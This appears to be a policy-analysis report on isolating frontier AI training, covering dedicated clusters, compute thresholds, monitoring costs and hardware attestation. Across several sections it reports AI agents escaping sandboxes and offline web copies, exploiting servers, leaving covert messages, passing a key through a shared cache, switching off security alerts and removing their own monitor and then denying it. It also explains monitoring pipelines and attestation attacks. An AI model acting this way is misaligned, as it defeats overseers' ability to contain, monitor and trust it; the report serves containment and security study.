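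Thiergart would prefer to make the system much simpler, since every added component is something else to attack. But she listed the design of a radically simplified set of training software as another open problem, so there is no known training equivalent of RAND's design yet.

Training has one advantage over a public inference service because no customers need to connect to it. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the security problems multiply once an analysis must also cover inference and other functions. If a developer can host the tools and web pages used in training inside the cluster, fewer outsiders have a reason to connect to it.

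### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI moved partly in this direction after the July incident, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first steps. The company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then opened a more restricted way to run code and reviewed the remaining workloads individually to decide which could safely resume.

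Under the new rules, any workload that runs code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox. So does any software that the model's output could compromise, such as a program that opens and scores files the model has produced. OpenAI also added network controls designed to stop an attacker who compromises one workload or supporting service from directly reaching the internet or other internal networks. In July, a compromised package proxy had given the agents such a path.

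OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. The strictest rules applied to security-related work and to Astra, a model it had not yet released. In August, engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to environments that met the new standard.

OpenAI's next large change was to build an offline copy of the web. Agents can search and browse this large, indexed collection of pages without touching real sites. This also stops them from leaving messages for one another there, as some of OpenAI's agents had done on obscure websites.

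The copy was already in use on 20 September, when a model got out of it by exploiting a misconfigured resolver for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training and, according to its statement in ETV Bharat, resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October after strengthening its containment.

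In a post on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep the browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments they need inside the closed environment, and may communicate only with authorised agents. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". The policy will last until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget notes that OpenAI didn't specify what those safeguards would be.

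Some connections for metrics, logging and authentication had remained after July. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack the environment, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI then installed patches and tightened the restrictions. This is good evidence that the small supporting services deserve as much attention as the main network. These services are also hard to give up, because a developer that receives no logs from a cluster will learn about problems inside it later, if at all.

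OpenAI comes closest to describing a separate cluster in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). There it lists sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". Such a cluster can still serve many projects at once, and OpenAI does not claim there to have reserved it for one training programme or given it its own building. Since August, the company has described stronger isolation between workloads, a much more closed network and fewer shared services, which is well short of a wholly separate cluster. OpenAI concludes from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

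### Anthropic's October step

Anthropic published a similar decision on 9 October about evaluations, the tests that a developer runs on its models. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public tests and moved others offline. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, relaying TechCrunch, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic cut off access for all internal evaluations. Neither report describes a ban covering all of Anthropic's training.

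In one of the cases behind the decision, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a weakness in a script there and exploited it to run commands on the university's server. Reserved hosts would not have prevented this, because the model needed only an open connection.

Anthropic also plans to move its internal agents to centralised infrastructure with robust isolation, according to UA.News. This should make it easier to monitor the agents and apply the same restrictions to all of them. It could also make more agents depend on the same supporting services, so that all of them could exploit a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package proxy. Neither news report mentions a cluster reserved for a single training programme.

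## Which training runs justify a dedicated cluster, and at what cost?

A separate cluster for every experiment would be far too expensive, so a developer or regulator needs a test to identify which training runs need stronger isolation. The test could be based on how much computation a run uses, what the model can do, or whether the model will use tools during training.

### Counting operations

Two laws already single out models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Neither law requires a dedicated cluster, but a rule that did could use the same thresholds.

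A rule about dedicated clusters would have to take effect before the first training step, which is earlier than some existing rules apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that meet either law's definition, but mainly once OpenAI has deployed them.

A developer can estimate a training run's total operations in advance. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the usual approximation of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. A model that applies 100 billion weights to 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. That is just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. If we assume that 10,000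 accelerators each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, they would cross the EU's threshold in 29 days and California's in nine and a half months.

Total training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A fairly small model trained mainly to find security flaws could fall below both thresholds, while a much larger one without that skill could exceed them. Training compute is a better guide to how attractive the weights are to a thief, who gets the result of the computation without paying for it.

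### Splitting a run into parts

A developer could appear to stay under a threshold by splitting one run into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a bank transfer so that no part is large enough to report. Under both laws, all the computation that goes into a model counts toward the threshold, so splitting a run doesn't exempt the developer, though it could go unnoticed if nobody adds up the jobs.

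The simplest way to split a training run is to run the parts one after another. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could become two jobs of 6 × 10²⁴, perhaps on different companies' clouds, with the second job starting from the first one's partly trained weights. Seferis and Fist consider this the cheapest method because the technical work hardly changes.

The parts can also run at the same time, with each account training a copy of the model on its own share of the data and the copies occasionally exchanging updates. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, this needed about 500 times less communication than ordinary training, but the models had at most a billion weights and ran on four servers. The Agora run has since trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet, but that model is still small compared with a frontier model. A third option is to disguise training as a finished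 model answering questions, for example by adding fake internet traffic.

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect all of this. The companies already record which hardware a customer rents and for how long, how much data goes in and out, and how much energy the job uses. They also know who pays. If they reported large jobs to one another or to a regulator, somebody could add up the parts. Seferis and Fist expect this to be harder politically than technically because several governments would have to cooperate.

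Detection also doesn't need to be perfect. A typical frontier run lasts about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would accept a run longer than about 18 months. If hiding a run stretched it to three years or more, the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

The proposal relies on a cloud company that has no stake in the run. But a developer that owns its data centres keeps its own records, and the largest developers are the most able to build data centres. Developers would also have a stronger motive to cheat than they do today, because reporting a large run costs little, whereas a dedicated cluster could cost many millions of dollars. A threshold that works well enough for reporting may therefore work less well for requiring a dedicated cluster.

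### Testing what the model can do

Whether OpenAI's strictest safeguards apply to a model depends partly on its capability. They apply to Astra because OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that the model might have a critical level of cyber capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes that level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

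Others want a similar trigger for the whole industry. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts thought ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for models with the strongest cyber skills. In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries signed an open letter asking developers to air-gap "cyber-capable" models by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories see the air gap as a starting point and want an international body to standardise containment methods that would allow more outside access. A regulator would still have to decide what level of capability makes a model "cyber-capable".

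This trigger is the one most directly tied to the danger, but it comes late. Developers' safety policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a developer tests its model each time total training compute doubles, and the model crosses the threshold just after one test, the developer won't find out until the next. By then, about half of the training so far will have taken place on ordinary machines after the model crossed the threshold.

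Moving the run to a better-protected cluster at that point helps only from then on. Earlier checkpoints may still be on shared storage, and a thief who has already copied one can continue the training elsewhere. The move also takes time, as OpenAI found with Astra.

A developer can avoid some of this by judging a new model by its predecessors. OpenAI requires its new monitoring for any tool-using reinforcement learning or evaluation with models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. A developer could similarly assume that a larger successor to a dangerous model will be dangerous too, and start it on the protected cluster. The assumption would sometimes be wrong, and the developer would have paid for protection it didn't need, but that seems better than discovering the danger when the weights are already on shared machines.

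### Looking at the kind of work

The type of workload is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer knows before a run starts whether the model will run code, use a browser or call other tools, and doesn't need to measure anything. OpenAI uses workload type alongside capability. Its rules on stronger sandboxes and cyber-related work depend on both the workload and the model.

Taken alone, the trigger is both too broad and too narrow. It would include a student's tiny model learning to use a calculator, but it would exclude pretraining, where the model usually has no tools, even though pretraining produces weights that may be well worth stealing.

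The triggers therefore work better in combination, with each used to decide on the protection it suits. High training compute is a good reason to separate storage and administration, because it indicates what a thief would gain. Tool use is a good reason to keep the sandboxes on their own hosts, and evidence of dangerous capability is a reason to tighten both protections. The case for a wholly separate cluster is strongest when a developer expects a very large model to have dangerous skills and plans to train it with tools. Few runs are likely to meet all these conditions.

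### The cost of lost pooling

Sharing a cluster saves money because projects rarely need the most computing power at the same time. Suppose a developer has three projects that each need 10,000 accelerators at their busiest, but never more than 20,000 in total, because one is usually preparing data or analysing results while another trains. A shared cluster would need 20,000 accelerators, while separate clusters would need 30,000, or 50% more, for the same work.

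In general, the extra capacity that separation requires is the sum of the separate peaks minus the peak of the combined use. If all three projects in the example peaked together, a shared cluster would also need 30,000 accelerators, so separation would require no extra chips. If their peaks never overlapped and they needed nothing in between, 10,000 shared accelerators would be enough, and separation would triple the number required.

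Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, so the rates used here are only illustrative. At one dollar per accelerator per hour, 10,000 extra accelerators would cost $87.6 million a year (10,000 × 8,760 hours). At two dollars, they would cost about $175 million.

Smaller gaps in a schedule cost money too. If Reflection had left Beam's cluster idle for the 1.7 days it spent on other work, it would have wasted about half a million dollars at the same two-dollar rate. Each separate cluster also needs its own spare hosts, because it can't use those of another cluster.

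### What OpenAI's delays and monitoring cost

OpenAI has published more than most developers about the cost of stronger isolation, though it gives few amounts. In August 2026 it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it added that the pause had not stopped all research, since some workloads resumed under stronger controls. A second pause followed the lapse of 20 September and lasted eleven days, according to the French technology site Clubic.

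These delays are only rough evidence about dedicated clusters, because OpenAI was moving existing work into safer environments and improving its monitoring at the same time. A developer that planned a separate cluster from the start might avoid much of the disruption. It could also stop that cluster after an incident and let its other projects continue.

The delay probably cost more than the rent on idle machines. If 10,000 accelerators stood idle for eleven days at two dollars an hour each, they would waste about $5.3 million, far less than the $175 million a year for the extra machines in the example. A company that releases a model late can lose much more than $5.3 million in sales, or fall behind a competitor. The Next Web reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

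OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, which includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious violation in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

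The 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If 8,000 of the 20,000 accelerators in the shared cluster were generating monitored attempts, monitoring would need about 1,600 more, or 8% of the cluster. Separate clusters would need 10,000 additional accelerators. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web points out, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead. OpenAI also says the overhead varies widely between workloads.

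Monitoring looks cheap in this comparison, but the two measures serve different purposes. Monitoring can detect an agent misusing a tool it is allowed to use, which a separate cluster would not prevent. But it only helps if someone acts on the alert. On 20 September, the alert reached OpenAI's staff less than twelve minutes after the outside chatbot first replied to the model, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. According to Clubic, the model still continued for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

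Agents can also weaken monitoring. In early October, during internal programming tasks, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitoring module, then denied it. According to OpenAI, both had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission. It is harder for an agent to accidentally get around a missing network connection, which is a good argument for some physical separation as well.

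Testing an isolated cluster's defences also takes compute. OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack the company's new defences during the September pause, and it has since reserved what it calls "substantial compute" for continuous attacks of this kind, according to its statement in ETV Bharat. OpenAI now uses the results to help decide whether frontier training can go ahead. A developer with several dedicated clusters would have to test each one, unless it built them all to the same design.

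### What a separate cluster leaves exposed

Separate machines don't stop a rogue administrator or a malicious software package from a supplier. A dedicated cluster can have fewer people to vet and run less software, but the developer has to make those reductions deliberately.

Restricting what staff can see also makes their work harder. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, relaying the Financial Times, describes limits on information inside OpenAI that some staff found almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said. OpenAI later refined the rules but kept the principle. It would still be a poor choice for a developer to spend its whole security budget on separate hardware and leave out these restrictions.

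A dedicated cluster also doesn't isolate agents in the same run from each other when they share a host. In tests OpenAI ran during its September pause, two agents in separate sandboxes on one server passed a secret key through the processor's cache, although they shared no network or files. Other agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape from a microVM. One of the flaws was in Kata Containers, a widely used isolation program, and its developers have since fixed it.

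The complete answer would be a separate host for each sandbox, but nobody does this on a large scale because it would take too many machines. DeepSeek's platform holds up to 380,000 sandboxes on about 160 hosts, so it would need roughly 2,400 times as many. A scheduler could instead put attempts at the same task on different hosts, since those agents have the most to gain from sharing answers. That would cost much less, but it would not stop agents from communicating for other reasons. According to Engadget, OpenAI chose to fix the flaws it found and add monitoring checks for agents trying to collaborate.

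Another objection is that a single configuration error can defeat any amount of isolation. Such an error caused the lapse of 20 September 2026, in an environment that OpenAI had recently strengthened. Critics of dedicated hardware could argue for spending the money on better engineering instead. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October letter, blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering errors, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

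LeCun may well be right about the cause, but engineers will go on making errors, so the choice of hardware should depend on how much damage an error can do. If only software settings separate a cluster from the internet, a mistake in those settings can connect it, even if the cluster has no other users. If there is no physical link, somebody would have to install a cable to connect it. A cluster that runs a single kind of work also needs fewer exceptions in its network rules, so there are fewer places to make a mistake. The objection therefore has more force against a "dedicated" cluster with reserved hosts and an ordinary network than against one with no physical link to the outside.

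### Who can still use it

Steven Adler warns that a full air gap would practically require researchers to move into the data centre. OpenAI's current arrangement avoids this by letting researchers run experiments remotely, while the models can access only an offline copy of the web.

Under this compromise, a developer can restrict the model's access more tightly than the staff's, but anyone who steals a researcher's account or takes over a laptop can still get in. That may be acceptable to a developer worried mainly about its own agents. A developer that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service would have to limit remote access much further, and then Adler's warning applies.

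Adler doubted the benefit when a company acts alone. A rule covering every large developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, at least within the countries that adopted it, but it would not make the isolation more effective.

Closing off the internet may also make a model's training and tests less realistic. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet*, a French article that draws on reporting by The Verge, explains that an agent in a sealed sandbox can't show how it would behave among real servers, login systems and other agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well training on a cached web compares. The loss of realism seems more serious for a final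 test of how an agent behaves in the world than for the months of training beforehand, and it doesn't apply to a cluster that has reserved hosts but keeps its internet connection.

Small developers and universities worry instead that they couldn't afford to comply. Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million, based on research from 2024, and point out that only a handful of companies can afford the infrastructure. Most others rent. A compute threshold would protect small projects well. For example, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. A trigger based on tool use alone would give small projects little protection, because even small models now learn to use tools.

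Separate clusters for the most capable models could also make it easier for attackers to choose a target. But storing a model's weights at fewer sites lowers the risk of theft. Suppose each site with a copy has a 2% chance of a successful break-in every year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one break-in is then about 18% with ten sites and 2% with one, and a developer with only one site can spend its whole security budget there.

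The calculation changes if one secure site holds models from ten developers, because a single break-in could expose them all. Sabotage does more harm if it destroys the only copy of a model than if it destroys one of several. A developer can limit that danger by keeping an encrypted backup elsewhere, provided it stores the key separately.

### Cheaper arrangements

A developer can get part of the benefit of a dedicated cluster by reserving hosts only for work that uses tools. These hosts are much cheaper to set aside than accelerators because sandboxes mostly need ordinary processors. There are also fewer of them. DeepSeek's unit has about 160 sandbox hosts, while 10,000 accelerators would fill 1,250 hosts at eight GPUs each. If sandboxes have their own hosts and a guarded connection to the training machines, code that escapes from a sandbox doesn't land on a machine that holds the weights.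 This does little against a dishonest administrator or a thief who goes straight to the storage.

Projects could also take turns on a protected block of accelerators. Before each handover, the operator would have to clean and check the machines and change the access keys. A two-day handover each month would use about 7% of the block's time. In the three-project example, taking turns could be much cheaper than buying 50% more accelerators, as long as the projects could plan their busy periods. This arrangement works less well for a developer whose researchers want a few hundred GPUs at short notice.

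Governments could pay for secure capacity and lend it to universities and small companies. Users would then split the cost of guards, gateways and specialist staff, which hardly depends on the size of any one project. But they would also share the staff and probably the storage, which would bring back some of the sharing that dedicated clusters are meant to remove. The facility would also need rules about whose work runs first, to avoid interruptions like the two-week one on the Alps supercomputer during the Apertus project.

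Companies may not want to put their most valuable weights on a government's machines. For them, and for anyone who can't afford to leave accelerators idle, trusted execution environments could be a cheaper substitute for a dedicated cluster, because they are supposed to protect a workload even from the operator of the machine it runs on.

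## How can hardware attest to the environment a model is trained in?

A customer who rents a machine can't see whether it contains a trusted execution environment or just software imitating one. Remote attestation lets the customer check this over a network before sending anything secret.

Suppose a developer stores its encrypted training data and latest checkpoint with a cloud company and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The developer wants to release the key only to a machine that runs the right training program in protected memory, so its server acts as the verifier.

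### One attestation, step by step

The verifier first sends the machine a nonce, a long random number never used before. The machine has to include the nonce in its signed reply. Otherwise the cloud company could record a good reply, load altered software and then send the recording.

Next, the machine measures its firmware and software by hashing each program before it runs. A small piece of code that nobody can change hashes the firmware, the firmware hashes the next program, and so on. The chip keeps a running value, which it updates by joining the latest hash to the old value and hashing the result. Later software can add to this value but can't reset it, so altered firmware can't hide that it ran.

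The chip then signs the nonce and the measurements with a private key. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that this key is unique to the device and comes with a certificate from the vendor. If the cloud company edits the measurements on their way to the verifier, the signature becomes invalid.

The signed reply should also include a fresh public key whose private half exists only in the machine's protected memory. Without this key, the cloud company could let a genuine machine reply and then send the secrets to a different one.

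The verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates to the manufacturer's own. This rules out a program that imitates the chip, unless somebody has stolen a real chip's key. The verifier then compares the measurements with a list of approved values. An unexpected value could mean that somebody has tampered with the training program, or that the host still runs firmware with a known flaw.

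The verifier releases the decryption key only after these checks, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a key broker service decides whether to release the key. The Trusted Computing Group considers enforcement essential, since a verifier that only writes its results to a log nobody reads does nothing for security. A key broker enforces the checks by withholding the key from a machine that fails them, so the machine can't decrypt the files.

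### Accelerators and the links between them

Intel's main technology for this, TDX, encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system never has. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Neither is enough for training, because most of the computation happens on GPUs.

NVIDIA therefore gives the GPU its own measured boot sequence. The GPU opens an encrypted session with its driver, which runs inside the processor's protected memory, and produces a signed report separate from the processor's. The verifier has to check both reports and confirm that this GPU is attached to this virtual machine.

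On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, one protected virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a host. But data travels unencrypted between the GPUs over NVLink, a fast connection, according to *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, a blog post by the vendor Chutes. Chutes points out that software on the host cannot reach this traffic, so an attacker would have to attach a device to the circuit board. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic.

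NVIDIA's confidential containers make all this available to ordinary cluster software. Each group of containers runs in a small protected virtual machine created by Kata Containers, the program in which OpenAI's agents found a flaw. An escape from the virtual machine should do less damage here, because the hardware is meant to stop even the host from accessing the other protected machines.

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA, it has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and is the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment". The verifier then has to treat dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one system. NVIDIA described this as a challenge in the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), where it also presented a way to link several hosts.

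A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks of 72 GPUs each. Before a training job could start, every machine would have to pass attestation and set up encrypted connections with the machines it exchanges data with. A machine returning from repair would have to pass attestation again before it received any keys.

False alarms are a greater problem in large clusters. If each healthy host independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing its check, the chance that all 1,250 hosts in a 10,000-GPU cluster pass together is 0.999 to the power of 1,250, or about 29%. Spare hosts would help, but the Trusted Computing Group warns that the largest AI machines have almost no spare capacity, and that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected.

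### How much it slows training

Most published performance figures are for inference. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, for example, reports 98% of normal performance for models in use. Maintaining that performance is harder during training because the GPUs exchange far more data.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the best current measurements of how confidential computing affects training performance. Asad and Grunseid trained models on one host with eight B200 GPUs and two Intel processors, first with confidential computing on and then with it off.

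| Model | Number format | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, all used for every token | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some used for each token | Not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown from protection during training as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 24% result. They recommend training in 16-bit instead of 8-bit. On their machine, 8-bit was slightly slower even without protection, but a developer whose training runs faster in 8-bit would lose speed by switching.

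The arithmetic inside each GPU ran at full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchanged. Copies between GPUs ran 11% to 18% slower, and a very small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

Transfers between a GPU and the host's processor slowed much more, from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second in one direction. At the lower speed, loading 100 gigabytes onto a GPU would take about 29 seconds instead of two. This delay hardly matters for a job that runs for hours between restarts.

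Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, so they have a stake in the findings, and they assumed that the security works. Engineers would also lose some of their usual tools, because the protected mode disables detailed GPU profiling and timing to avoid leaks.

A more serious gap is that Asad and Grunseid used only one host. In an ordinary cluster, a GPU can send data straight to the network card. The protected mode on the system they tested blocks this, so data sent between hosts has to pass through both hosts' processors, on a path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A GPU with a 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, could use at most a fifth of it. The 13% figure may therefore not hold for a run on thousands of hosts. A newer standard called TDISP would let the GPU and network card exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the tested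 system did not support it.

An older university study shows how much encrypting communication between GPUs can slow training. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with trusted execution environments (TEEs) as without them. Training GPT-2-XL, a small language model by today's standards, took 41.6 times as long.

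Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own programs because NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so these figures don't describe today's hardware. The researchers could check the imitation against a real protected H100 only with a single GPU.

The GPUs combined their results by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each one had to encrypt or decrypt a message 4 × (n − 1) times per exchange. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per training step, so with four GPUs, each one performed 4 × 3 × 142, or 1,704, of these operations per step. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. A developer moving to protected hardware may therefore have to redesign how its training program communicates.

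Protecting a shared cluster looks cheaper than using separate ones. If protection lengthened every training step by 13%, the shared cluster of 20,000 accelerators in the three-project example would need 2,600 more to do the same work. At two dollars an hour each, those would cost about $46 million a year, compared with $175 million for the 10,000 more that separate clusters would need. A 50% slowdown would eliminate the saving.

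### What a correct measurement leaves open

An approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The package proxy that OpenAI's agents exploited in July could have passed attestation, since it was the program OpenAI meant to run.

The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about the list of approved values. A hash means little to a customer until it is tied to something like an audit or a public copy of the program. A vendor could pay for one audit that all its customers rely on, and could also publish each version in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Such a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, but it makes it hard to give one customer a malicious version and hide it afterwards.

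This is awkward for training teams that change their code every day. If the developer approves each version automatically, an insider can get a bad one approved, but having a person review every version slows research. The developer can instead carefully review the parts that handle keys and outgoing data and let researchers change the rest, provided the reviewed parts can contain anything the other code does.

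A measurement also describes the software as it was when it started, so an attacker can take over the training program an hour later without changing the hash. A measurement of the program doesn't cover the dataset, as in the hospital example, or a settings file that the program reads later. The program can hash those files and add the hashes to the signed report, but someone still has to compare them with a record of the data and code.

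NVIDIA lists several other risks that its confidential containers don't cover. The operator can refuse to run a job or stop it halfway. Applications also have to protect their own network connections and storage. For example, encryption alone doesn't stop the operator from replacing today's checkpoint with last week's, so the training program would have to keep a protected record of which version is the latest.

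Timing can still leak information. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host can infer data from how a protected virtual machine uses shared caches. Intel recommends writing the protected software so that its memory accesses don't depend on secrets. AMD gives similar advice in its own *TDXRay* and says its technology isn't designed to stop such leaks. This advice is easier to follow in a short encryption routine than in a large training program that uses many outside packages.

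### Forged attestations

Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed they could extract such a key with cheap equipment. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), summarises the attack, which worked on a fully updated Intel server.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. The researchers placed a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot to watch the encrypted data passing through. They built it for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They also changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through that module.

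The attack exploits how these processors encrypt memory. With the same key, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer who can't read the data directly can still recognise when it comes up again.

That was enough to break the signing process. To make a signature, the processor picks a secret one-time number, k, and uses pieces of it to look up entries in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table, then worked out k by watching which entries came up during a single signing. This type of signature consists of two numbers, r and s. Anyone who has them and knows k and the hash h of the signed message can calculate the private key as (s × k − h) ÷ r, using the scheme's modular arithmetic.

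With this key, the researchers could sign any attestation they liked, even for software running with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads outside the protected area. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes TEE.fail as defeating the latest protections of all three chip makers. In NVIDIA's case, the researchers didn't have to extract a key from a GPU. They defeated the connection between the GPU's report and the processor's, which would still have fooled a customer relying on both.

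A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor is especially vulnerable, because an attacker can buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports about machines elsewhere.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6, and repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor already in use, can't change how memory encryption works.

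Intel's older technology for personal computers used better encryption, which varied the encrypted result on every write and resisted this kind of attack. However, it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version handles up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

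The vendors' position is more reasonable in a guarded data centre than on a machine in a stranger's home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes the armed guards and biometric locks at Google's sites. But it also estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes, so a dishonest technician might be able to carry it out during a short maintenance visit.

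The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack published in 2026 in which a malicious cloud host misdirects memory traffic inside an AMD processor while it starts up. The host can then read and write all of a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate without physical access or running code inside the virtual machine, so locks and guards would not stop the attack. The only defences would be a fix from AMD, which verifiers could then require, or an operator that chooses not to attack its customers.

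Most proposals for dealing with physical attacks add information about where the chip is and who looks after it, which the chip can't measure itself. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* advises anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection, and says that owners can use certificates to identify their machines. *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation endorse particular machines. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) includes the option of having an outside party certify the physical location, combined with sensors that detect intruders.

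These measures help a great deal against an attacker with a server at home, because that server's key would no longer be on the list. But they again require trust in people and buildings, which attestation was supposed to reduce.

### When attested shared hardware can replace a dedicated cluster

The table compares attested hardware shared with other tenants with a dedicated cluster that has its own hosts and network but uses no attestation.

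| Concern | Attested shared hardware | Dedicated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant's program on the host | Can't read the protected memory, though timing may leak something | No other tenants |
| An operator's administrator working remotely | Can't read the data or change the program unnoticed, barring flaws such as Fabricked; can stop the job | Can usually read and change everything |
| Someone who can open the server | May extract keys for under $1,000 | Can attach equipment and read unencrypted memory |
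| A flaw in the training program | Remains | Remains |
| Agents of one developer passing messages | Remains | Remains |
| A false claim by the machines' owner | Signed evidence, which the owner may be able to forge | No signed evidence |
| Extra accelerators in the three-project example | 2,600, if the slowdown is 13% | 10,000 |

Attested shared hardware can be a good substitute for a dedicated cluster when a developer is worried about other tenants and the cloud company's remote staff but trusts the company to keep the machines physically safe and up to date. One example is a hospital that adapts a model to its patient records on eight rented GPUs. The job fits on one host, where the slowdown is known, and the program rarely changes. A separate cluster would cost far more and might give the hospital less protection from the people who run the machines.

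The case for sharing hardware is much weaker for a frontier run on thousands of hosts, because encryption could slow communication between them enough to outweigh the savings. That assessment may change once someone publishes measurements of encrypted training across many hosts.

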